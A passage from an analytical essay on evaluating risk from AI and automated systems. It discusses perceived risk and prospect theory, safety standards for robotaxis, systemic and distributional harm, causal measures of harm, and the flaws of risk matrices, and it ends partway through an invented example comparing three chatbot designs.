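Counting distress or lost skill adds to the list of losses, while measuring losses by perceived risk changes the weight given to each. Arguments for using perceived risk usually start from the work of the American psychologist Paul Slovic.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic summarises surveys in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League members ranked them 22nd. Unlike the public's rankings, the experts' rankings followed the number of people each hazard kills in a year.

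To explain the public's rankings, Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on characteristics such as whether the risk is voluntary, is new or could kill many people at once. The characteristics fell into two groups, and ratings within each group tended to rise and fall together. One group, which Slovic calls dread, combines fear with a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The other, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

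When Slovic and his colleagues asked for the number of deaths in an average year, League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest figure of all 30 hazards, but they expected far more deaths in a disastrous year. They thought the risk was high even though they agreed with the experts that the average was low, just as someone might prefer Fleet A, with its one certain death a year, to Fleet B, with its rare disaster.

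The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg later objected that the strong correlations come from averaging many people's answers. Dread and unfamiliarity are better at predicting which hazards a group will fear than how worried a given person will be. However, a regulator concerned with the public as a whole may need only the averages.

### How people weight small probabilities

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles, gives perceived risk a formula. People act as if they replaced each probability with a decision weight. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted the curve

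$$w(p)=\frac{p^{0.69}}{\bigl[p^{0.69}+(1-p)^{0.69}\bigr]^{1/0.69}}$$

| Probability of loss | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.00007 | 72 |
| 0.001 | 0.0084 | 8.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.040 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Fleet B's 0.001 chance of 1,000 deaths gets a score of 0.0084 × 1,000, or 8.4, while Fleet A gets 1. Prospect theory also raises the size of the loss to the power 0.88, which reduces the ratio from 8.4 to about 3.7. Each further death then counts for less than the one before, which is the opposite of the disutility curve that Evans and Verlander recommend. People can therefore be too alarmed by the probability of a disaster and not alarmed enough by its size.

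Kahneman and Tversky offered the theory as a description of choices, not as advice. An evaluator who used it as advice would get different results depending on whether the event was defined as a trip or a year. Suppose a rider takes 1,000 robotaxi trips a year, each with a one in a million chance of death. The expected loss is about 0.001 deaths whether one counts by trip or by year. The decision weight for the year is 0.0084, but the weights for the separate trips add up to 0.072, almost nine times as much, so a company and its critics could each choose the unit that suited them.

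The curve is also extrapolated far beyond its data at these levels. Tversky and Kahneman fitted it to 25 graduate students' choices between gambles for money, in which the smallest probability was 1 percent. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues found in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) that people who learn about a risk from experience tend to err in the other direction. They give rare events too little weight, partly because most of them have never experienced one. A robotaxi passenger may be too nervous on the first trip and too relaxed by the hundredth, although the risk per trip hasn't changed.

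### How safe people want automated cars to be

Surveys suggest that the public will expect self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, with some answering about human drivers and others about self-driving cars. The researchers compared the risk levels that equal shares of the two groups accepted, and estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half the respondents wanted a risk about 100 times lower than the present traffic risk.

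If people applied these standards to injury crashes, Waymo would meet the lower one. Its reported 82 percent reduction makes its cars about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers. To be 100 times as safe, it would need a 99 percent reduction.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, attribute the demand that self-driving cars be much safer than human drivers to two biases that they found in studies of more than 4,500 people. People distrust algorithms, and they think they drive better than average. Someone who believes they crash half as often as the average driver will want a car at least twice as safe as average before letting it drive.

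That belief is more rational than it sounds. Suppose 90 of 100 drivers have one crash each over some period and the other ten, who drink or text, have 11 each. The average is two crashes, so 90 percent of the drivers are twice as safe as the average. They would increase their risk by switching to a car only slightly safer than average. The case for letting that car on the road depends on the other ten drivers switching too. An evaluator who dismissed the whole demand as bias would miss the added risk to the 90 safer drivers.

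### Models of perceived risk in driving

Engineers also model perceived risk from moment to moment, so that automated cars don't frighten their passengers. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, define a "risk field" over the road ahead. Its value at each point is how likely the driver thinks the car is to end up there. The field is strongest just in front of the car, weakens with distance, and reaches further ahead as the car speeds up. The model multiplies the field at each point by a number for how bad it would be to hit whatever is there, then adds up the results. The simulated driver slows down or steers away whenever the sum exceeds a threshold.

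Suppose the field is 0.05 at a parked van and hitting the van is assigned a loss of 100. The perceived risk is 5, and if the driver's threshold is 3, the car slows until the field at the van drops to 0.03. With this rule, the model reproduced how people behave in seven situations, including narrow lanes, bends and oncoming traffic. The calculation is an expected loss that uses the driver's beliefs instead of measured frequencies. He, Happee and Wang (2024) later proposed a different measure, based on how much braking and steering the car would need to avoid a collision. It generally predicted people's risk ratings better than three earlier models.

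These models help to design a comfortable ride, but they can't replace an estimate of the actual risk. A driver who hasn't thought of children perceives no added risk from a child hidden behind the van. In fog, the car's radar may detect a stopped lorry that the passenger can't see, and the passenger will then feel safest if the car does not brake.

### Whether perceived risk belongs in the evaluation

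In a University of Stavanger podcast, Aven rejects the sociologist Ulrich Beck's claim that risks and perceptions of risk are the same, because perception also includes how much people like or dislike what might happen, which a professional description of risk should leave out. But he thinks laypeople sometimes judge risk better than experts do. Experts often consider only probabilities, expected values and historical data, while the public may respond to uncertainty that those figures don't show.

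Someone who fears robotaxis may have several reasons at once, and an evaluator can treat each of them differently.

| Reason for the fear | What an evaluator can do with it |
|---|---|
| "Nobody knows how these cars fail" | Check the evidence and report a range for the probability |
| "I can't stop the car" | Give passengers a stop button, and test whether it reduces harm |
| "I never agreed to this" | Set a separate limit on the risk to people who don't use the cars |
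| "I lie awake worrying about it" | Count the distress as a loss |
| "They crash every week, I saw it on the news" | Publish the crash rate, and add no weight |

The objection about consent is the oldest. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. Slovic doubted that choice explains the whole difference, since imposed risks are often also catastrophic and uncontrollable. Regulators nevertheless apply a similar principle. Britain's upper limit on the risk of death is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, who have some say over their exposure and are paid.

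Assessing each reason separately seems better than multiplying the whole loss by a fear factor, because one reason can be right when another is wrong. A fear factor would also give too little weight to hazards that people don't notice. In *Psychological harm*, Osman (2025) reviewed research on connected household devices and found that users worry most about crime and invasion of privacy, rather than psychological harm. If regulators weighted losses by perceived risk, the distress that Fearnley and colleagues want to include would count for less than it does now.

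### Counting fear twice

A regulator who adopts both proposals at once may count the same fear twice. Take Fleet B again, and value a death at 10 million. Suppose also that a survey puts the residents' distress about the fleet at 5 million a year. (How to put distress into money at all is a separate problem.)

| Method | Yearly loss, in millions |
|---|---|
| Expected deaths only | 10 |
| Expected deaths plus distress | 15 |
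| Deaths weighted by the prospect-theory curve | 84 |
| Weighted deaths plus distress | 89 |

If residents give the disaster extra weight because they dread it, the last row counts their dread twice, in the weight and in the 5 million. The weight also adds 74 million, although the survey found that the distress it is supposed to reflect was worth only 5 million. Adding the distress to the expected deaths avoids both problems. A regulator may still want an extra weight for some other reason, such as the lack of consent, but should then state that reason and derive the weight from it.

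Fear can also change what people do, and an evaluator should count the resulting harm as a further loss. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more of them died on the roads over the following year as a result. If people avoid robotaxis out of fear and crash more often in their own cars, the evaluator should include the injuries from those crashes in the total, with no extra weight for the fear that led to them.

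If distress counts as a loss, a regulator who only minimises the total loss would have to count concealment as a safety improvement. If the company hid the software fault from the residents, their distress would disappear and the yearly loss would fall from 15 million to 10 million, but the chance of 1,000 deaths would stay the same. To avoid this, the regulator needs a rule that the company must disclose the fault, even if disclosure raises the total loss.

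## Harm in social terms

Critics of AI also worry about harms that, unlike distress or physical injury, have no identifiable victim. For example, if generated news stories leave voters unable to tell which reports are true, elections may work less well. Fearnley and colleagues call such effects systemic harms, meaning broad damage that extends beyond individuals to communities, social structures or ecosystems.

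An evaluator can add social harms to the list of losses. Some researchers instead keep the list as it is and change the formula, either by adding a term for how well people and organisations work with an AI system or by making the result depend on who bears the harm.

### Systemic harm as a loss

Some of the pressure to count systemic harm came from government. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the institute said it would study "future societal harms", including systemic discrimination and influence on democracy. The discussion paper for that year's AI Safety Summit listed societal harms alongside misuse and loss of control. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wanted "AI safety" to cover misinformation that erodes democratic institutions and poor working conditions in the AI supply chain. In February 2025, however, Britain renamed its institute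 the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Fearnley and colleagues describe a taxonomy by Renee Shelby and others, who reviewed the literature and sorted the harms of algorithms into five groups. The last column of the table below gives a rough judgment of how well a tester could measure the harms in each group.

| Harm | What the system does | Can a tester measure it? |
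|---|---|---|
| Representational | Reinforces the low standing of a social group, for example by stereotyping it | Partly, by rating outputs |
| Allocative | Withholds opportunities, resources or information from marginalised groups | Often, by comparing decisions about similar people |
| Quality of service | Fails more often for some groups than for others | Yes, by comparing error rates |
| Interpersonal | Damages relationships, privacy or a person's control over their life | Partly, from complaints and surveys |
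| Social system | Damages society at large | Hardly at all |

Fearnley and colleagues give two reasons for leaving systemic harm out of safety assessments. The practical reason is that such harms are slow and indirect, and depend on politics, culture and the economy as well as on the software, so a tester who looks only at a model's outputs can't see them. The other is that "safety" would come to mean everything good. After the 2023 summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched the word to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American workplace-safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retrain laid-off workers.

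The practical objection is convincing for the last row of the table. To estimate the expected loss from weakened elections, an assessor would have to estimate how much one chatbot changes elections over many years and in many countries, with everything else held constant. The objection is much weaker for the rows on allocation and quality of service. If a robotaxi fails to detect 2 percent of light-skinned pedestrians and 4 percent of dark-skinned ones, an ordinary test can show the difference, and the resulting injuries are physical.

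Albergotti's comparison also offers limited reassurance. The workplace-safety agency can ignore discrimination because the United States has a separate agency and law for it. Fearnley and colleagues propose a similar division, in which "safe AI" deals with physical and psychological harm and "ethical AI" deals with social, political and economic harm as well. Suppose a benefits system wrongly tells a claimant that they owe 2,000 pounds. The safety assessor would count the claimant's distress but leave the financial loss to the ethicists. That works only if an ethicist has the job and the power to stop the system.

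Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026), in *Beyond the Triplet*, object to leaving out harms that nobody can measure cleanly. They would keep Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios, probabilities and consequences and add four things: who bears the harm and who benefits, how the harm builds up over time, whether people agreed to the risk and have a say in it, and whether analysts know which kinds of harm to look for. Some of this would stay as written judgment beside the calculation rather than be converted into numbers.

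### What the field of AI safety should cover

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This broad definition includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation as much as work on bioterrorism.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare this definition with two narrower ones by how well each serves the concept's purposes, which are to explain why the field's central projects belong together and to help reduce harm. One rival limits the field to catastrophes from future systems. They reply that most technical work, such as making models robust to attack, concerns present systems and isn't specific to catastrophes. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data. The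 other rival treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, and much work on regulation.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety leaves out some values, so it isn't as broad as Tasioulas feared. Suppose a benefits system makes accurate decisions but gives claimants no explanation and no way to appeal. The definition mostly excludes questions about whether anyone has the right to use such power, or about justice for people already harmed.

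The argument that the broad definition reduces harm is weaker. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a research community that ranks projects only by how much harm they are expected to prevent. Such a community would prevent more harm than any community with a narrower focus. Real funders can't rank projects this way reliably, because they would have to compare a small reduction in hiring bias with a small reduction in the chance of a disaster. A narrow focus might prevent more harm if people tend to neglect dangers that haven't happened yet.

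Their conclusion is also compatible with some of what the York group says. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are defining a field of research, and researchers can study questions that no assessor could settle before a product is released. The two groups disagree more directly about how AI companies should be organised, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

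### A multiplier for people and organisations

Flehmig and colleagues would change the formula for risk. They studied systems in which an AI gives advice and a human operator acts on it, and in the risk formulas they reviewed they found no term for how well the AI, the operators and the organisation fit together. (They call the review targeted, not exhaustive.) They therefore put a new variable, socio-technical alignment or STA, in front of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets:

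$$R = \text{STA} \times \{\langle s_i, f_i, c_i\rangle\}$$

Here *s* is a scenario, *f* its likelihood and *c* its consequences. STA ranges from above 0 to 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a good fit lowers the value and so reduces the risk, and a bad fit raises both. The value depends on three parts: how well the system and its developers communicate what it does and where it fails, how competent the operators are and how far they trust the system, and how strong the organisation's training and safety culture are. STA falls below 1 only if all three are good.

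Flehmig and colleagues give the example of a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. If hydrogen escapes, an AI predicts whether the gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds. A warning gives operators time to act before an automatic emergency shutdown. In a "naive" design, the AI has few safeguards. A "safeguarded" design adds one component that monitors the AI and another that checks its input data. A conventional analysis would probably find the safeguarded design less risky because the AI misses fewer leaks. Flehmig and colleagues argue that the total risk could rise, because the additions may confuse operators, demand more skill from them and produce conflicts between the AI, the monitor and human judgment.

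That is a good point, but an analyst can make it without the new variable. Suppose the automatic shutdown fails once in 100 times, and an accident happens if it fails and the operators have not already dealt with the leak.

| Design | AI gives a warning | Operators act on it in time | Accidents per 10,000 leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 90% | 90% | 19.0 |
| Safeguarded, operators unaffected | 98% | 90% | 11.8 |
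| Safeguarded, operators confused | 98% | 75% | 26.5 |

The additions help only if operators still act on more than about 83 percent of warnings. The 75 percent figure already reflects the confusion, so an assessor who then multiplied the result by an STA of 1.5 for poor training would count the same weakness twice and report about 40 accidents. Flehmig and colleagues explain the effect of alignment through the probabilities in their diagram. They concede that the traditional equation can include this effect, but they worry that analysts will forget to include it.

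The multiplication is also undefined, because the triplets are a list, not a number. Flehmig and colleagues say only that the sign "indicates interaction". If STA is 2 for the warehouse robot, with its expected loss of 2,000 a year, the analyst could double either the probabilities or the losses. Either choice raises the expected loss to 4,000, but doubling the probabilities also makes a death twice as likely, while doubling the losses leaves its likelihood unchanged.

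One multiplier can't fit every scenario, because operators' lack of training matters a great deal when someone has to respond to a warning but hardly at all when a valve bursts and the automatic shutdown works. The multiplier's ceiling of 2 also looks too low. If operators in the safeguarded design ignored every warning, accidents would rise more than eightfold, from 11.8 to 100 per 10,000 leaks.

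Nuclear analysts avoid most of these problems by applying multipliers to single steps. In SPAR-H, a method developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they start with a baseline probability of human error and adjust it for time pressure, training, procedures and similar conditions. Flehmig and colleagues assign no values to STA in the hydrogen case and acknowledge that the case does not validate it. The three parts of STA would be a useful checklist for someone filling in the column on operators.

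### Harm as a shortfall

To identify who bears a harm, an evaluator first needs a definition of harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) propose that an action harms a person if two conditions are met: the action leaves the person below a default level of wellbeing, and taking it instead of an alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one.

The default separates harming people from failing to benefit them. A diner who doesn't tip leaves the waiter worse off than if they had tipped. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, it is natural to set the default at receiving a tip, so the diner harms the waiter. Where nobody expects a tip, the diner only fails to benefit the waiter.

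One of their examples is an automated car that finds a stationary car in its path on a highway. It will hit the other car in eight seconds, but the rules require giving a driver ten seconds to take over. The car therefore steers into a safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob, less badly than the collision would have. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. If being uninjured is the default, the car harmed Bob on either side's account. The manufacturer can reply that the only alternative was a worse crash. Bob counts an alert as another alternative, and if he is right that he would have avoided the obstacle, the car had a better option. Applying the definition shows that the two sides disagree about which options the car had, though it doesn't settle who is right.

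In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern turn the definition into a number:

$$\text{harm}=\max\bigl(0,\ \min(d,\,u(o'))-u(o)\bigr)$$

Here *u*(*o*) is the person's wellbeing in the actual outcome, *u*(*o′*) is their wellbeing in the better outcome that an alternative would have caused, and *d* is the default. If being uninjured is worth 1 and Bob's injury leaves him at 0.5, the harm is 0.5. The minimum in the formula keeps people from being blamed for not doing what they could not have done. For example, if a $20 tip is customary but a diner has only $5, leaving $5 does no harm.

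This measure can distinguish between options with equal expected losses. Suppose half the patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Under either treatment, 20 percent die, but doctors prefer Treatment 1. Jonathan Richens and colleagues earlier explained this preference by comparing each treatment with doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues compare each option with all the others and take being cured as the default. Extending their calculation to untreated patients gives the first row.

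| Option | Patients who die | Harmed, by Richens's measure | Harmed, by Beckers's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 20% | 10% | 20% |

By Richens's measure, a hospital that treats no one does no harm, even though half its patients die. Beckers and colleagues rightly object to that. But a defender of expected loss can ask why the patient should care about the difference between the two treatments, since someone choosing beforehand has an 80 percent chance of survival with either.

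Minimising harm can also mean giving up large benefits. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, medication keeps a patient stable at half of full wellbeing, while surgery restores full health but carries a small risk of death. If the patient has grown used to the medication and the default is 0.5, the medication does no harm and surgery has an expected harm above zero. Minimising expected harm therefore means choosing medication even if surgery kills only one patient in a million. Few patients would turn down that operation, but Beckers and colleagues see an advantage in a measure that discourages risking a good-enough outcome.

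The choice of default alone can decide the result. Beckers and colleagues ask whether a hospital may kill a healthy man, Billy, to save five patients with his organs. They set the default as everyone's present state of health and conclude that leaving Billy alone harms nobody. That follows only if the patients' default is to die of their illnesses. If their default is to stay alive in their present health, the formula implies that refusing the transplants harms all five, and adding up the harms might favour killing Billy.

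### One certain victim or 100 small risks

Beckers and colleagues reject simply adding up each person's harm as a general rule, because doing so assumes that one unit of harm means the same for everyone and ignores who the victims are. They imagine two policies that each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000. One harms only members of a poor minority, while the other harms a random selection of people. The sums are equal, but most people would judge the policies very differently.

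They suggest adding a fixed penalty whenever the average harm in a group named in advance exceeds the population's average by more than a set margin. Suppose the population's average harm is 0.01, the minority has 5,000 members, the margin is 0.1 and the penalty is 500. If all 1,000 victims come from the minority, its average is 0.2 and the score rises from 1,000 to 1,500. If 540 of the victims come from the minority, its average is 0.108, which exceeds the population's by slightly less than the margin. No penalty applies, even though the minority's members are 22 times as likely to be harmed as everyone else. A penalty that grew with the gap would avoid this abrupt cutoff, but someone would still have to draw up the list of groups.

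Harm can be assessed for groups as small as one person. *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (2021) describes a policy by listing each person's probability of harm. Expected harm is the sum of these probabilities, so policies with the same sum count as equal by that measure. According to the paper, many public debates begin only after a government has reduced total harm to a roughly fixed level, and then concern who should bear it. Its example is the American military draft, for which the government considered several ways of randomising who had to serve.

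A company can either harm one named member of a group of 100 people with certainty or expose all 100 to a 1 percent risk of the same harm. The expected number of victims is one in both cases.

| Rule | One named person | 100 people at 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of the risks | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the squared risks | 1 | 0.01 |
| Limit of 2% on anyone's risk | Fails | Passes |

The plain sum ranks the two options equally. Its best defence comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that a fair judge should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone affected. Such a judge faces a 1 percent chance of harm under either option, and so has no reason to prefer one. The named person can reply that they don't have an equal chance of being anyone else.

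Squaring the risks gives extra weight to the people at highest risk, but it also means accepting more victims. A company using this rule would be indifferent between harming one named person and exposing 10,000 people to a 1 percent risk, which would harm about 100 of them. That seems far too many. With an exponent of 1.1 instead of 2, the company would accept about 1.6 expected victims to spare the named person, which more people might defend.

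A limit on each person's risk is easier to check, but it does not cap the total risk. A company could expose a million people to a 1 percent risk and still comply. It could also meet the limit by spreading the danger across more workers, as in the warehouse with 50 robots. A regulator who sets such a limit also needs to monitor the total.

Beckers and colleagues also consider replacing each probability with the weight that people seem to give it. This doesn't reliably protect the named person. With the prospect-theory curve for losses, a 1 percent risk counts as about 4 percent, so the 100 people score 4 and the named person scores 1, and the rule would favor harming the named person. If people instead treat small risks as zero, the rule would favor protecting the named person, but the harm to the 100 would count for nothing.

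Such weights may explain what people do. The philosopher Alastair Norcross noticed that people worry little when five million drivers each run a one in a million risk of death to buy headache medicine, but a great deal when a poisonous gas exposes as many people to the same risk, though about five would die in either case. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people neglect the familiar risk and exaggerate the frightening one. In another example, they give a fatal accident on a single trip a weight of zero to explain why buyers want driverless cars to travel at the speed limit when slower cars would have half as many fatal accidents. At the one in a million risk they assume, a regulator who used that weight for a fleet making ten million trips a day would ignore five avoidable deaths a day.

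### Judging beforehand or afterwards

Whether spreading a risk makes it fairer depends on when one judges its fairness. Each arrangement below has one expected victim among the 100 people.

| Arrangement | Highest individual risk | Number of victims |
|---|---|---|
| One named victim | 100% | Exactly 1 |
| A lottery picks one victim | 1% | Exactly 1 |
| Separate, independent risks | 1% | None (37%), one (37%) or more (26%) |
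| One shared fault | 1% | None (99%) or all 100 (1%) |

Someone who judges by people's chances beforehand will prefer the lottery to naming a victim. The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 that a fair lottery gives everyone a chance of being spared, which seems to matter even if the result is no better. Everyone in the lottery could also have accepted a 1 percent risk in return for some benefit, but the named victim had no such option.

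Someone who judges outcomes afterwards sees one injured person whether the victim was chosen by lottery or by name. Giving extra weight to the worst off doesn't separate the two cases, because both victims are equally badly off. But this person can distinguish the lottery from the shared fault, which might injure everyone at once. Someone who looks only at individual chances can't, because everyone's risk is 1 percent under either the lottery or the shared fault.

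Judging fairness beforehand is also difficult because the chance assigned to each person depends on what the assessor knows. Suppose a robotaxi fails to detect a pedestrian in 1 percent of encounters. If the misses are random, 100 pedestrians who each meet the car 100 times will each be missed once on average. If the car instead misses every wheelchair user and no one else, and one of the 100 uses a wheelchair, that person will be missed all 100 times. Until someone breaks down the results by type of pedestrian, everyone appears to face the same small risk, so a company that judged fairness by known chances would have a reason not to do that analysis.

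A regulator can deal with this by judging chances on the information a reasonable test would reveal, including results for wheelchair users. Most people seem to care about both chances and outcomes, since they would rather choose a victim by lottery than name one, and would also want to know whether one fault could injure all 100. No single number in the tables above reflects both concerns, but reporting the highest individual risk alongside the distribution of the number of victims would.

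### Risks that everyone has reason to fear

Anthony De Luca-Baratta, in an essay for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that the gravity of a risk depends partly on how widely it spreads. An action is a grave risk to a society if it could affect a large enough part of that society to give any member legitimate cause for concern. Legalising drunk driving in a city would be a grave risk to its inhabitants because they all use the roads. An atomic bomb in Times Square would be a grave risk to New Yorkers, but one on Pluto would not be a grave risk to anyone on Earth.

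The definition explains why people treat some dangers as public matters. But it leads to the opposite conclusion from that of people who want to protect the named victim. If a company exposes 100 people to a 1 percent risk, each has something to fear. If it instead names one victim in advance, the other 99 have nothing to fear, and the risk to the group is no longer grave under the definition. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi that endangers only wheelchair users would not be a grave risk to the city. Applying the word "legitimate" also requires an unstated judgment about probability, since almost anything could conceivably affect anyone.

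De Luca-Baratta uses the definition for cases in which one outcome would be terrible and nobody can calculate the probabilities. He argues that people in such cases should choose the action that seems least likely to lead to the worst outcome. He applies this rule to automated cars that must either sacrifice their passenger or hit a crowd. He fears that people won't buy cars that might sacrifice them, and that many will then die in ordinary crashes that automated cars would have prevented. He concludes that the cars should always protect their passengers.

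He says the rule needs no knowledge of probabilities, but "least likely" is a judgment of probability, if only a ranking. He also makes an exception for cases where side effects would cancel the benefit, and checking for that requires the kind of comparison he thinks is impossible. The case was not completely inscrutable either. In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan had published surveys in which people approved of cars that sacrifice passengers to save more lives, but preferred to buy cars that protect their own passengers. This supports his guess about buyers, but doesn't show whether the extra sales would save more people than the crashes into crowds would kill.

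### Who chooses the weights

Each of these proposals requires someone to decide which groups to protect, what default to use or how much extra weight to give certain victims. A critic can object that these are political choices and engineers have no mandate to make them. Troxell and colleagues answer that engineers already make such choices. Before anyone can calculate an expected loss, someone has to decide what counts as a loss, whose losses to include and how to weigh them. They don't think this makes risk analysis unscientific, because hazards are real and the probabilities still have to fit the evidence.

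Equal weighting is therefore also a choice, and harms can be weighted equally in several ways. Suppose one design would kill an 80-year-old with about 10 years left to live and another would kill a 30-year-old with about 50. The two designs are equally bad if every death counts the same, but the second is five times worse if every year of life lost counts the same. Counting every pound of damage equally treats the loss of a poor family's only car the same as an equally expensive scratch on a rich family's third car.

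Some weights are still better than others. Counting each death once is simple and hard for a company to manipulate, whereas a company could adjust a list of protected groups until its product passed. Anyone who proposes other weights should have to justify them openly. Troxell and colleagues want the people exposed to a risk to take part before the analysis begins, since they may know of harms that the analysts would leave out. If the analyst also publishes the unweighted harm to each group, people who reject the weights can substitute their own and recalculate the total.

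## Combining harms of different kinds

An analyst who gives extra weight to some victims' deaths is still adding only deaths. Adding deaths, months of distress and privacy violations together is harder, because a sum needs a single unit and these harms, like metres and grams, have no unit in common.

Multiplying likelihood by severity also requires scales on which ratios are meaningful. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) applies the psychologist S. S. Stevens's four types of scale to risk assessment.

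| Scale | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Kinds of harm |
| Ordinal | Ranking | Minor, serious, fatal |
| Interval | Differences | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Ratios | Probability, number of deaths |

Most severity grades are ordinal. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* gives the example of a doctor who rates improvement from 1 (none) to 5 (complete cure). Multiplying such grades by probabilities treats a 4 as twice as good as a 2, when the scale only establishes that it is better.

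### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with grades of likelihood along one side and grades of severity along the other. Each cell gives a priority, which many assessors calculate by numbering the grades on each side, for example from 1 to 5, and multiplying the two numbers.

| Hazard | Likelihood score | Severity score | Product | What the scores stand for | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
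| X | 2 | 5 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 deaths | 0.01 |
| Y | 4 | 3 | 12 | 1 in 100 chance of 0.1 death-equivalents | 0.001 |

The assessor will deal with Y first, although X's expected loss is ten times as large. Since the severity scores show only the order of the grades, the assessor could just as well have numbered them 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. X would then score 50 and Y 36, so the assessor would deal with X first, even though neither hazard had changed.

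In this example, each step in likelihood represents a factor of 10 and each step in severity a factor of about 32. Scores like these are logarithms, so adding them multiplies the quantities they represent. If the assessor multiplies the severity score by 1.5, to allow for its larger steps, and adds the likelihood score, X gets 9.5 and Y gets 8.5. The difference of 1 correctly represents a factor of 10 in risk.

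ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, adds scores for severity, exposure and controllability. The total sets how strict the development process must be, from level A to level D. But the borders between scores are vague. A driving situation gets an exposure score of 2 if most drivers meet it a few times a year, and 3 if an average driver meets it once a month or more, so it's unclear where six times a year belongs. An engineer can also choose to score exposure by how often a situation occurs or by how long it lasts. Krisper reports that scoring a borderline case one point lower can move a product from level D to level C and halve the development effort.

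*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 percent. It can also give the same rating to hazards of very different size. Matrices perform worst when the severe hazards are rare and the mild ones common, as with X and Y. In such cases a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than tossing a coin.

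Krisper retells an example from Cox and colleagues about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an older version of the US military's safety standard, both count as frequent. The small spills have negligible severity and get a medium rating, while the weekly spill gets a high one. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much. (The example assumes that damage rises in proportion to the weight of fuel. If the ground can absorb an ounce at a time but not ten pounds, the matrix may have the order right.)

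Similar problems affect failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers multiply scores for severity, probability and difficulty of detection into a "risk priority number". Krisper points out that the severity scale runs from annoyances to failures of safety, so it combines different kinds of harm without defining how many annoyances equal a death. If both are equally hard to detect, a safety failure with a severity score of 10 and a probability score of 1 gets the same number as an annoyance with a severity score of 1 and a probability score of 10. *Development and clinical implementation of a digital system for risk assessments* compared this number with a risk matrix for possible failures in radiotherapy. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.81 in one assessment and 0.49 in another. Some failures rated acceptable in the matrix ranked above others rated critical when the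 priority number was used.

The consultant Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices because they start useful discussions, keep workshops on track and show complicated data at a glance. These benefits are real, but none requires multiplying the scores. A team can place hazards on a grid with probabilities and numbers of deaths along its sides, then calculate from those figures. Krisper wants assessors to give up matrices entirely, while Cox recommends caution and a careful explanation of the judgments built into them.

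### Money and years of healthy life

Better numbers would fix the ranking of X and Y, but they wouldn't provide a common unit for different harms. Suppose a company has built a chatbot for people who want to talk about their problems and can release one of three versions. In the Private version, nobody reads the conversations. In the Reviewed version, staff read conversations that the software flags, without asking the users, and can call emergency services. In the Restricted version, the software ends any conversation about suicide and gives a helpline number, which upsets many of the people it cuts off. All the figures are invented.

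| Expected harm per year | Private | Reviewed | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Months of serious distress | 1,200 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Conversations read without consent | 0 | 40,000 | 0 |

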